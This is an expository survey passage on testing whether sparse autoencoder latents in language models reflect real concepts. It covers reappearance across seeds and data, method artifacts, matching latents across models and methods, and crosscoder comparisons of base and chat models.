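The latents that almost never returned were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones. Their descriptions were more often about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words", while stable latents more often had descriptions like "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". GPT-5 classified latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone, after being given labelled examples without being told what the labels meant.

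Lower activity alone doesn't explain why removing the unstable latents had so little effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the difference in activity, and removing the stable ones still had a far larger effect. But these effects are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that is active on one token in 10,000 could be important for that token and hardly affect the average.

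Reappearance also distinguishes a trained network from a random one, which auto-interpretation scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but some latents still had high-scoring descriptions.

### Different axes for the same space

A latent that doesn't return after retraining may still reflect a real concept. If the concept occupies a plane or a curve, many dictionaries can represent it equally well, and the seed may only have determined which one training reached.

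The result can depend heavily on the threshold, as the earlier example of eight points on a circle shows. Each direction in one dictionary is 45 degrees from the nearest directions in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.71. Every latent therefore counts as returned at a threshold of 0.7, but none does at 0.75.

The planted-feature test by Gerasimov and colleagues shows that real features can be unstable in this way. In a space of 32 dimensions, they planted 80 features in generic directions and 20 more in a single plane. Latents for the 80 returned in nearly every run, while those for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time. The runs still agreed well above chance on the plane that contained those 20.

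The recurring subspace they found in GPT-2 fits the same explanation but doesn't prove it, and they say some unstable latents may have other causes. If the subspace takes up 60% of the dimensions, a random direction has, on average, 60% of its squared length inside it. An analyst who wants to show that a lost candidate survives in a recurring subspace should first check how much of the squared length of random directions lies inside it.

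If retraining recovers the subspace but not the latent, the analyst can still make a claim about the subspace, for instance that the model's activations vary consistently across a certain group of texts.

Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs by pooling the latents from their dictionaries, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one that started from random directions and was given the same brief training. But as the first dictionary trained, some of its latents drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions do help with reconstruction.

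Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, go further and argue that a latent can have reliable effects even if it doesn't come back after retraining. They trained SAEs on small networks that solve equations from physics, and only 1 to 2% of latents had a match above 0.7 between seeds. They report that removing a latent nevertheless changed the solution mainly in one region, as expected if the latent represented something like a moving wave. But for four of the six equations, the effect was even more concentrated, on average, when they removed similarly active latents that they had not selected for any concept, so the concentration can't show that the selected latents represent those concepts.

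### Runs that share more than the model

Reruns are only informative if they are independent, and it is easy to overlook something they share. *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a widely used public collection of SAEs for the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) matched latents between neighbouring layers in this collection by comparing their weights, and asked a language model whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. The descriptions showed almost no agreement in the early layers, but agreement rose after the tenth, and they concluded that features persist over several layers.

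Paulo and Belrose later learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. They think the agreement between layers probably depended on this. Activations in all layers of a model have the same number of dimensions, so SAEs of the same size and design that share a seed can start with identical directions. If training leaves some trace of those starting directions, latents in different layers will resemble one another for that reason alone.

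Balagansky and colleagues found a poor fit when they paired latents by index number instead of matching them, so most latents had not simply stayed near a common starting point, as the simplest version of this objection assumes. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, which would produce some agreement whatever the seeds. The shared seed probably still contributed a good deal to the agreement, but measuring how much would require a second set of SAEs with a different seed for each layer.

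Most studies of reappearance, including those by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, also keep the order of the training data fixed. Lim and colleagues warn that this probably makes latents easier to match. The rates in these studies are best read as how often latents return when only the starting weights change. A candidate that returns under those conditions should also have to return when the data is reshuffled.

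### Changing the data, the dictionary size and the sparsity

Someone who reports a concept usually means that it exists for more than one choice of text and settings, so it makes sense to vary those too.

The amount of training data matters more for individual latents than for the usual quality scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller datasets. But by the strict test, only 2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Most of a dictionary's latents can therefore still be changing when its reconstruction has almost stopped improving.

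Even these figures may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,000 latents, that would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same weights. Runs with independent seeds would probably agree less.

More training data doesn't remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased it from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never returned fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

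Which latents come back also depends on the training text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one made from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match across any two collections. For principal components, the figure was usually near zero and never above 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't explain the SAE result by itself. The latents most likely to match were common in both collections, so if a rare candidate disappears when the text changes, the new text may contain too few examples of it. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs with different seeds also agree less when they are trained on text unlike the model's own training data. Training on text the model had written gave more agreement than training on instruction data, but less than training on web text.

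Small dictionaries tend to be more reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-latent SAE for which five runs matched 93% of the latents on average, though that result is weak evidence about a dictionary with 100,000 latents. But larger dictionaries are not always less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues made their dictionaries four times as large, the share of highly unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at one layer of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at one layer of Pythia-160M.

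The type of SAE and the number of active latents have a large effect too. These are some of the results of Gerasimov and colleagues for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Latents that return in at least 95% of runs | Latents that return in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
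| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.88 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |

Among the TopK dictionaries, allowing more active latents per token improves reconstruction but makes latents less reproducible. Lim and colleagues found a much steeper drop in reproducibility in Pythia-70M, where 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, but only 3% were stable with 256. Most latents in the second dictionary were never active, but even among the rest, only 16% were stable.

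In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained for stability directly by adding a small penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Among latents still in use, the share that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty switched off about 90% of the dictionary. In the case they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained in use, so the number of shared latents rose from fewer than 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one.

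Their results also show that reappearance rates carry over poorly from one study to another. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents had a match in direction above 0.7. Lim and colleagues used the same model, layer and type of SAE, but a different dictionary size and training recipe, and 64% of their latents had a match in both other runs. A candidate's rate is therefore most informative when the analyst compares it with the rates of other latents of similar frequency from the same runs.

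### Artifacts that come back every time

Retraining removes the effects of the seed, but not the effects of anything all the runs share, such as the loss, the settings and the text.

PCA shows that a component can reappear in every run and still be an artifact. PCA has no seed, so it returns the same artificial wave-shaped components every time it is run on the same smooth data. An SAE's loss can have a similar effect. Merging "starts with S" into the latent for "short" lowers the loss whatever the starting point, so retraining with a new seed can produce the same merged latent.

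The same goes for concepts that usually occur together. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and has room for only a few words. One word for the pair would save space, and anyone else with the same view and limit would have reason to invent it too. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, they found one that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In a dictionary of 131,072, separate latents covered these meanings. An analyst with only the small dictionary might have reported an abstract concept of transformation.

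Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity exposes such latents better than changing the seed. Peng and colleagues followed the latent for words that begin with "a" through a series of dictionaries of increasing size. It detected these words well in the smallest dictionary, got worse as more specific latents took over some of them, and recovered in the largest dictionaries. When they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared, which showed that the sparsity setting had caused the latent to miss those words.

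Choosing settings for their stability could make matters worse, because a latent could return in every run if every run mixed the same features in the same way. TopK dictionaries were more reproducible with fewer active latents, but in the synthetic tests of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, too few active latents mixed features together in every latent. They also treat unusual similarity among a dictionary's latents as a sign of such mixing, while Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours return most often. These results come from different models and data, so they don't show that stable latents are usually mixtures.

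## Looking for the concept with other methods and in other models

Retraining may not expose a latent that the loss creates, so it helps to look for the candidate in the same model with a method that works differently. This test rules out different things from looking for the concept in another model, though people often confuse the two. If an analyst trains an SAE on each of two models, both dictionaries may merge "starts with S" into the latent for "short", so a match between models doesn't rule out an artifact of the method. Two methods can also find the same concept in one model when other models don't have it.

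### What other methods look for

A second method helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first.

| Method | What it looks for | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Directions whose strengths are statistically independent and don't follow a bell curve | Misrepresents concepts that occur together; finds at most one direction per dimension |
| Non-negative factorisation (NMF) | A few parts that add up to the data and never cancel | Changes its parts when the analyst asks for a different number of them |
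| Clustering | Groups of activations that lie close together | Returns combinations, such as "blue square" |
| Transcoder | Sparse latents that predict a layer's output from its input | Repeats the distortions that sparsity causes |
| Parameter decomposition | Pieces of the model's weights, few of which matter on any one input | Merges pieces that the model always uses together |
| Probe | A direction that separates labelled examples | Learns anything that goes along with the labels |

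Clustering is a poor way to check whether a latent such as "blue square" combines two concepts, because blue squares lie close together and so tend to form their own cluster.

ICA can make the same mistake as an SAE with absorption, even though it has no sparsity penalty, so it isn't a reliable check for absorption. Suppose 10% of tokens have a parent feature and a fifth of those also have its child. The correlation between the parent and the child is 0.43, while the correlation between "parent without child" and "child" is only −0.04. ICA looks for independent components, so it favours the second pair, which is what an SAE with absorption returns.

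Unlike SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition use information about what the model does with its activations. They may therefore be able to separate cases like sets A and B in the first section, where the activations were identical and only the next layer differed.

A probe can reveal absorption only if its labels come from outside the dictionary. A latent's activation rule and a linear probe are both weighted sums, so a probe trained to separate tokens where the latent is active from tokens where it isn't can learn the same rule, including the exception for "short". The analyst should instead have a person or another model label fresh text, including text where the latent was inactive, according to the written description. They would label "short" as "starts with S", and the probe would then classify it that way even though the latent is inactive on it.

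### Each SAE design favours certain shapes

Switching to another type of SAE is the easiest change of method, but how much it changes depends on the two types. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which activations can make a latent active in each type. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents, those with the largest values, are active on each input. This suits concepts that differ in angle and all need about the same number of latents.

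Suppose the activations for three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3. No ReLU latent can be active for the middle concept alone, because any flat boundary that puts the point at 2 on the active side also puts the point at 1 or 3 there. A TopK SAE without bias terms can't isolate it either, because doubling or tripling an activation multiplies every latent's score by the same amount, so TopK selects the same latents.

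Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for one that it couldn't. In a second test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions, whereas the other designs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters.

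Their own design, SpaDE, gives each latent a landmark in activation space and makes the latent active when the activation is close to that landmark relative to the others. It reached an F1 of 1 on both of the two-dimensional clusters, partly because it suits compact clusters best. Hindupur and colleagues warn that it can split concepts too finely, and they studied only mutually exclusive concepts.

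So if a ReLU SAE and a JumpReLU SAE both return the candidate, the analyst learns little about whether the flat boundary created it. Agreement between JumpReLU and SpaDE would be more informative. Bhalla and colleagues describe the same divide more generally, between methods that treat a concept as a direction, along which an activation can reach any distance, and methods that treat concepts as points and require every reconstruction to lie between them.

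### A method with no training at all

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) uses a method much less like an SAE. It discards the size of every number in an activation and keeps only whether it is positive or negative. A concept is then a set of positions in the activation where the concept's tokens mostly share a sign, and a new token's score is the fraction of those positions where its sign matches theirs. The method doesn't minimize a loss or train a dictionary.

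The test covered 175 familiar concepts, with 50 hand-picked tokens each, in four language models, and used 100 random sets of 50 tokens as a control. The best single position for a real concept scored 0.85 to 0.88 on average, while 95% of the random sets stayed below about 0.65. This is good evidence that related tokens share signs, but weaker evidence about any one concept, because loosely related tokens are also likely to score higher than random ones. Fifty random words for tools would be a harder control for "kitchen utensils".

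The method can also search without labels, by grouping tokens whose signs resemble those of a starting token. It returned between 37,000 and 682,000 groups, depending on the model and the layer. With so many groups, almost any candidate will resemble one of them. To find out how close a match must be to count as evidence, the analyst can take 100 other latents that are active about as often as the candidate, move their activity to random tokens, and search for their best matches too.

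The method also can't discover a concept that depends on context, because it builds its groups from tokens that the model reads one at a time. In Gemma, the raw token embeddings gave more groups (481,000) than a late layer (423,000). A group that already exists in the embeddings isn't evidence of what later layers learned.

### Matching a latent in another model

An analyst can't compare directions between two separately trained models. The 17th number in one model's activations has nothing to do with the 17th number in another's, and the lists may have different lengths. But both models can read the same text:

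1. Choose text that neither dictionary's training data included.
2. Run it through model A and record the candidate's strength on every token.
3. Run it through model B and record every latent's strength.
4. Correlate the candidate with each latent in model B and keep the highest value.
5. Do the same for a baseline, so that there is something to compare this value with.

If the models split text into different tokens, the analyst first has to divide the text into spans that end at a token boundary in both models.

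If a rare latent is either on or off, a partner that is active on all the same tokens, and on twice as many tokens in total, has a correlation with it of about 0.71. If the partner is active on five times as many tokens in total, the correlation is about 0.45.

Bricken and colleagues compared two one-layer models that differed only in their seeds, each with its own SAE. The median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of the gap may arise because each latent had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had only 512. The comparison also has no baseline for how strongly a latent with no true counterpart would correlate with its best match.

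Latents that are active on the same tokens can appear to do different things. Each latent in these models raises or lowers the probability of every possible next token, and Bricken and colleagues also correlated these effects between latents. The Arabic-script latents had a correlation of 0.91 in activity but only 0.23 in effects. One pair, active on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, had a correlation of 0.98 in activity but a negative correlation in effects. Both latents strongly raised the probability of the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their effects on all other tokens looked like noise. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, similarity in activity and similarity in effects mostly agreed.

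Selecting layers and latents can also make matches look better. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) matched latents between two sizes of Gemma 2, and the average correlation was 0.70 for the most similar pair of layers. It rose to 0.74 after a filter removed latents that did not seem to represent concepts. A candidate can be compared with those figures only after going through the same choice of layers and the same filter.

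### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different seeds, and ran 100 million tokens through each. For every neuron $i$ in the first model they computed

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in one of that model's layers. The subtraction removes whatever similarity one would find by looking along arbitrary directions. A neuron whose best matches average 0.7 scores only 0.3 if random mixtures reach 0.4.

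Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 small. Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. Different neurons were active on a single word, a letter of the alphabet, the token after a comma, or places in Canada. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints.

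The other 99% of neurons may still represent concepts. If models store concepts in superposition, the same concept can be a neuron in one model and a mixture of neurons in another, and this test would miss it. Passing the test is therefore more informative than failing it. Nobody had to train a dictionary, so no dictionary loss could have produced the match. Bricken and colleagues make a similar point about their latents for base64, hexadecimal and capital letters. They had previously seen individual neurons for all three in models with an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

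### One dictionary for four model families

Those studies compared closely related models. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used four models of about a billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. When they trained a separate SAE on each model and matched the latents afterwards, the median correlation was about 0.44, well below the 0.72 for models that differ only in their seeds. However, the two studies also differ in many other ways.

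They then trained a single dictionary for all four models. Each latent has a separate activation rule and direction for each model. During training, one set of active latents is chosen for all four models, half the time by adding up their scores for each latent and half the time by using only one model's scores. The latent strengths computed from one model must also reconstruct the activations of the other three. After training, each model's active latents can be chosen from its own scores alone. With latents chosen this way, the median correlation was 0.79.

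It is unclear how much of the rise from 0.44 to 0.79 is a discovery about the models, because training rewards agreement directly, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that is useful for only one model makes it harder to reconstruct the others, so the loss discourages it. Their main reply is an experiment in which they froze the dictionary and fitted new models to it. These models, which they had left out of the original training, also reached 0.79. But each new model's activation rules were still trained on the latents that the original models had selected, much as a probe is trained on labels. The experiment therefore shows that the new models' activations contain the information, though an SAE trained on one of those models alone might well divide it up differently.

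The descriptions are better evidence because training didn't optimise the meaning of the latents. About 17% of the latents had a description that scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one of the four models, and these descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four. Across pairs of models, the descriptions' clarity scores had a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.37 for faithfulness, which concerns a latent's effect on the output.

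For testing a single candidate, the most useful part of the paper is a small search for 13 kinds of concept that earlier research had reported. For each kind, Ognev and colleagues wrote eight matched pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. A latent passed only if it responded more to the texts with the concept in all four models, and if the new texts that activated it most strongly also showed the concept. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead. The paper presents six that passed, including one for positive or negative evaluation that worked in two languages.

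A shared dictionary can perform very well on average and still leave out concepts that only one model has. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes an SAE trained in a space that several models share. This SAE kept 94 to 99% of the usefulness of separate SAEs, but an unusual concept could easily be in the 1 to 6% that was lost.

### High-low frequency detectors

The best-known example of an unexpected feature that turned up elsewhere comes from vision. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each is active where fine texture meets a smooth or blurred area, such as the edge between a sharp microphone grille and an out-of-focus background. Researchers had expected to find neurons that detect edges and curves, but not ones that detect this kind of boundary.

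The article first establishes what the neurons respond to, using images generated to activate each neuron as strongly as possible, the photographs that activate it most, and artificial patterns that vary in angle and difference in fineness. Some of the photographs had no object boundary, only a change in texture such as the text of a watermark, so "boundary detector" would have been the wrong description.

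They then looked at how the network builds the neurons. NMF on the incoming weights gave two parts, one that responded to fine patterns and one that responded to coarse ones, and each detector combined the two in a different arrangement. The architecture might have made these parts look cleaner than they were, because InceptionV1 has a bottleneck just before that layer that itself resembles a factorisation. They found similar parts in networks without the bottleneck, which ruled out that artifact.

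The detectors appeared as single neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places instead of objects had approximate ones. The article presents these matches as pictures, without a correlation or a baseline, so it is hard to say how close they are. Still, the detectors match in what they respond to, how they are built and how deep in the network they are, which seems unlikely to happen by chance.

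Later work found evidence of the detectors in mice, but it is less direct than is sometimes claimed. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) weren't looking for the detectors in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice, trained a neural network to predict the responses, and used it to create 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all activate that neuron strongly. When they showed the images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, compared with a prediction of at least 85%.

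Many neurons required a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view and responded to any piece of a certain texture in the other. In about 77% of neurons, the textured part favoured finer detail. In their discussion, Ding and colleagues point out that this resembles high-low frequency detectors. The textured part also tolerates shifts, so the two features are similar but not identical.

The checks in the mouse study are a good example for interpretability research to follow. Ding and colleagues changed the predictive network's architecture and the way they generated images, and the results held. Recordings with electrodes instead of fluorescence gave similar values. In living mice, images built to match the two-part description produced 86% of the original response, while images with one texture throughout produced 31%. However, the most direct test of frequency used artificial patterns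 on either side of a boundary, and the researchers ran it only in the predictive network. That network is convolutional, like the image classifiers, so it may share some of their tendencies.

### When models agree because their data does

Two models trained on the same text have the same regularities to learn. Bricken and colleagues estimate that at least one token in 10,000 of their training data is part of an abbreviated PLOS journal name, so it isn't surprising that both of their models had a latent for these abbreviations. Their separate latents for letters and digits in base64 probably come from the tokenizer. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit, and any model with that tokenizer could learn the same distinction.

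A concept that two models share because of their data can still be real, since models learn most of what they know from data. But some agreement appears without any learning. Single-word latents like the one for "Stark" would match almost perfectly between two random networks, so the analyst should repeat the matching on untrained copies of both models and count only the agreement beyond that baseline. The test is stronger when the models have different tokenizers and training text, though models from different companies probably still share a good deal of text from the web.

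A failed match is harder to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries differ from seed to seed even on one model, so model B may represent the candidate even if its dictionary has no matching latent. The candidate's best correlation across reruns on model A gives a rough ceiling for the correlation to expect on model B. Model B's dictionary may also split the concept among several latents. To check, the analyst can train a probe on model B's activations to predict the candidate's strength. If the best single latent has a correlation of 0.4, the probe reaches 0.9 on fresh text, and a probe on an untrained copy of model B does much worse, then model B contains the information in another form.

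If the probe fails as well, the concept may be specific to model A. This counts against the claim that language models in general have the concept, but not against the claim that model A has it. If the claim is that fine-tuning gave a model a new concept, we should expect unrelated models to lack it, and the most important comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning.

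## Checking whether fine-tuning added a concept

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on conversations to make a chat model, which answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Fine-tuning might give the model new concepts, or it might mostly teach the model when to use the ones it has. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described thousands of features that seemed to belong to only one of the two models. A year later, another group repeated the comparison on a smaller model and found that most of the features that seemed new were artifacts.

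### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate SAE on each version wouldn't settle the matter, because two dictionaries can differ a great deal even when the model is the same. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained a single dictionary on both versions at once, which they called a crosscoder. Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder takes the base model's activation $x^{\text{base}}$ and the chat model's activation $x^{\text{chat}}$ at the same layer. A latent has one strength, computed from both activations, but two directions:

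$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i^{\text{base}} \cdot x^{\text{base}} + w_i^{\text{chat}} \cdot x^{\text{chat}} + c_i\big),$$

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} .$$

The loss adds the squared errors of the two reconstructions to a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x^{\text{base}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|\big) .$$

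In the SAE of the first section every direction had length one. Here training can change the lengths, and they are what the analyst wants to know. If the base model lacks a concept, the latent's base direction has nothing to reconstruct, so the penalty should shrink it to zero. The relative norm expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\big(\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_i^{\text{base}}\|\big)}\right).$$

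A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions are equally long, and 1 if it has no base direction. A latent that scores at least 0.9 is usually called "chat-only", which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear clusters by relative norm, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive cluster contained between 4,000 and 5,000 latents. The researchers called the work preliminary and couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

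There were other reasons to be cautious about the exclusive latents. If they were real, fine-tuning must have removed about as many concepts as it added. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found the same symmetry in similar models. They also found that exclusive latents were active roughly ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated kinds of text, and traced this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error for two models, so an exclusive latent has to be useful on many more tokens to get a place, which it can do by combining several concepts.

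### How an old concept can lose its base direction

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes two ways the crosscoder loss can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that both models have.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 4 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and let $\lambda = 2$. If the latent contributes an amount $a$ to the base reconstruction, the base model's part of the loss is

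$$(1 - a)^2 + 2a = 1 + a^2 ,$$

which is smallest when $a = 0$. The best base direction therefore has length zero. For the chat model, the loss is $(4 - a)^2 + 2a$, which is smallest when $a = 3$. The relative norm comes out as 1, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of the chat model's strength. The true strengths would have given 0.875, too low to count as chat-only.

This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths together. If it used their joint length instead, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$, giving a base direction of length 0.5 to a latent with a chat direction of length 4 would raise the total by only 0.03, not 0.5. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a crosscoder with the joint length doesn't produce exclusive latents at all. Adding the lengths therefore produces the exclusive latents that are meant to reveal new concepts, but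 it also produces false ones.

The other fault is latent decoupling, in which other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in both models. The chat model has it on 100 tokens and the base model on 100 tokens, and 80 of these tokens are the same. Two dictionaries reconstruct this perfectly:

| | Faithful dictionary | Decoupled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
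| Latents | Shared (80 tokens), chat-only (20), base-only (20) | Chat-only (100 tokens), base-only (100) |
| Total penalty, divided by $\lambda$ | 80 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 200 | 100 + 100 = 200 |
| Total number of activations | 120 | 200 |

Both dictionaries have the same loss, but the decoupled one needs one fewer latent, leaving a latent free to represent something else. The decoupled dictionary's chat-only latent looks like a new concept, even though the base model represents that concept on 80% of the same tokens.

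BatchTopK, the SAE design that keeps a fixed average number of latents active per input, should handle both problems better. It has no penalty on the lengths, so nothing forces a weak base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which favours the faithful dictionary, with its 120 activations, over the decoupled one.

### Latent scaling

To find out how often these faults occur, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It ignores the latent's base direction, which may be wrong, and measures how much of the chat direction is present in the base model's activations. For a latent $j$ and a set of target vectors $y_1, \dots, y_n$, one for each token, they find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the targets:

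$$\beta_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big\|\beta f_j(x_t)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_t\big\|^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_j(x_t)\, \big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_t\big)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_t f_j(x_t)^2} .$$

In a simple case where the latent and the concept are each either on or off, $\beta_j$ is the concept's strength in the targets times the fraction of the latent's active tokens where the targets contain the concept. The ratio of the base model's $\beta_j$ to the chat model's is near 0 if only the chat model has the concept on those tokens, and near 1 if both models have it equally.

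The choice of targets determines which fault the ratio detects. For the error ratio, the targets are what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A concept lost to shrinkage is still in that remainder. For the reconstruction ratio, the targets are the crosscoder's reconstructions, which contain the concept if other latents have taken it over. These are the ratios for the two examples:

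| | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage (strengths of 4 and 1) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling (80 of 100 tokens in common) | 0 | 0.8 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example qualifies. The cut-offs are above zero because a really new direction can still overlap with the directions of other features.

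### Most of the supposed new concepts fail

They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the original L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. By relative norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only in the L1 crosscoder and 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

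The table gives their results for five pairs of models, under a more lenient rule that counts a latent as false only if its ratio is above 0.6. The last two rows compare a model that already had some fine-tuning with a version that had more.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labelled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
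| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical text | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder was least reliable for the narrow fine-tuning in the last two rows, where almost every latent it labelled as new was a false positive. Minder and colleagues also examined another research group's L1 crosscoder for Gemma and found the same faults.

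The medical and reasoning models may still have learned something new, despite the zeros for BatchTopK. BatchTopK favours shared latents, because it selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This gave more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed both tests did not increase. The relative norm also misses some latents. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice as many as were labelled chat-only using the norm.

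Latent scaling uses the same activations as the crosscoder, so Minder and colleagues also checked whether the latents affect the model's output. On 512 conversations, they replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base model's, plus the contributions of selected latents. They then ran the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's usual ones. Over the second to tenth tokens of each response, adding every latent closed 78% of the gap left by using the base model's activations alone.

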